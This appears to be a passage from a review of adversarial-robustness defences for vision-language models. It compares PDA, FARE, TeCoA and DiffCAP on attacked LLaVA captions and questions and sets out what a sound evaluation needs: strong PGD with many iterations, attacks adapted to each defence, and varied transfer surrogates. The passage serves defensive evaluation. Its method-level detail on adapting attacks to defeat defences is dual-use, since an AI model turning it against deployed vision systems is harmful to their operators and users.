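*PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) defends a vision-language model without changing the model or the image. A separate language model paraphrases the user's request and breaks each paraphrase into simple questions about objects, colours or positions. The vision-language model answers these questions, and the language model combines the answers. For captions, PDA uses two paraphrases and five simple questions.

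Xu and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B with PGD at 2/255 and scored its COCO captions with a CLIP-based measure:

| Defence | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.858 | 0.753 |
| TeCoA | 0.811 | 0.783 |
| FARE | 0.835 | 0.806 |
| PDA | 0.860 | 0.774 |

PDA recovered about a fifth of the performance lost to the attack, and FARE about half. PDA's advantage is that it doesn't reduce performance on clean images and also works on commercial models whose weights are secret. However, it is slower. In a classification test, the full method took 15.5 seconds per image instead of 4.5.

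The gains were larger on short answers to questions, where PDA raised accuracy under attack from 44.5% to 75.4%. JPEG compression alone reached 68%, and combining it with PDA gave 77%. PDA also remained effective on questions and class labels at budgets up to 8/255, against transferred images, and against PGD that averages over paraphrases and question lists.

The attacks used to test the defence were probably too weak to support much confidence in PDA. They left the undefended LLaVA with 44.5% accuracy at 2/255 and 39% at 8/255, while Schlarmann and colleagues' staged attack had left the same model with 2.9% at 2/255 on questions from the same dataset. PDA's design also has an obvious weakness against attacks on the encoder's features. These attacks don't depend on the prompt, so rewording the question can't recover information that the encoder has lost.

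### What a sound test needs

A test of a defence should start by attacking the undefended captioner. If the attack can't bring the captioner's CIDEr close to zero, or force the target caption nearly every time, it is too weak to evaluate a defence. The number of iterations matters most at small perturbation budgets. At 2/255, Schlarmann and colleagues' targeted attacks on undefended LLaVA succeeded 59.3% of the time after 500 iterations and every time after 10,000. In a test with only 500 iterations, a useless defence could have appeared to stop about 40% of attacks.

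The attack should also be adapted to the defence. An attack on a random transformation should average over many draws of it. An attack on a detector should include the detector's score in its loss, and tests of a defence that rewrites prompts should include a feature loss on the encoder. An adapted attack can be weaker than a plain one, as with DiffCAP, so the tester should run both and count the worse result for each image.

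Schlarmann and colleagues tested FARE against transfer attacks using images made on captioners with ordinary CLIP encoders and no input diversity, which is a mild test. A fuller test would use both an ordinary and a robust surrogate, each with and without input diversity (p above zero and p = 0), because diversity can weaken attacks from robust surrogates.

Clean scores should come from the same images as the attacked ones, with the defence switched on. Fu and colleagues' main table gives LLaVA's clean COCO captions a score of 115.5 without DiffCAP and 120.4 with it, but these scores may come from different sets of images. The 115.5 matches the score in *Robust CLIP*, which covers a much larger set. In Fu and colleagues' later test at 8/255, DiffCAP lowered the clean score from 125.9 to 122.2.
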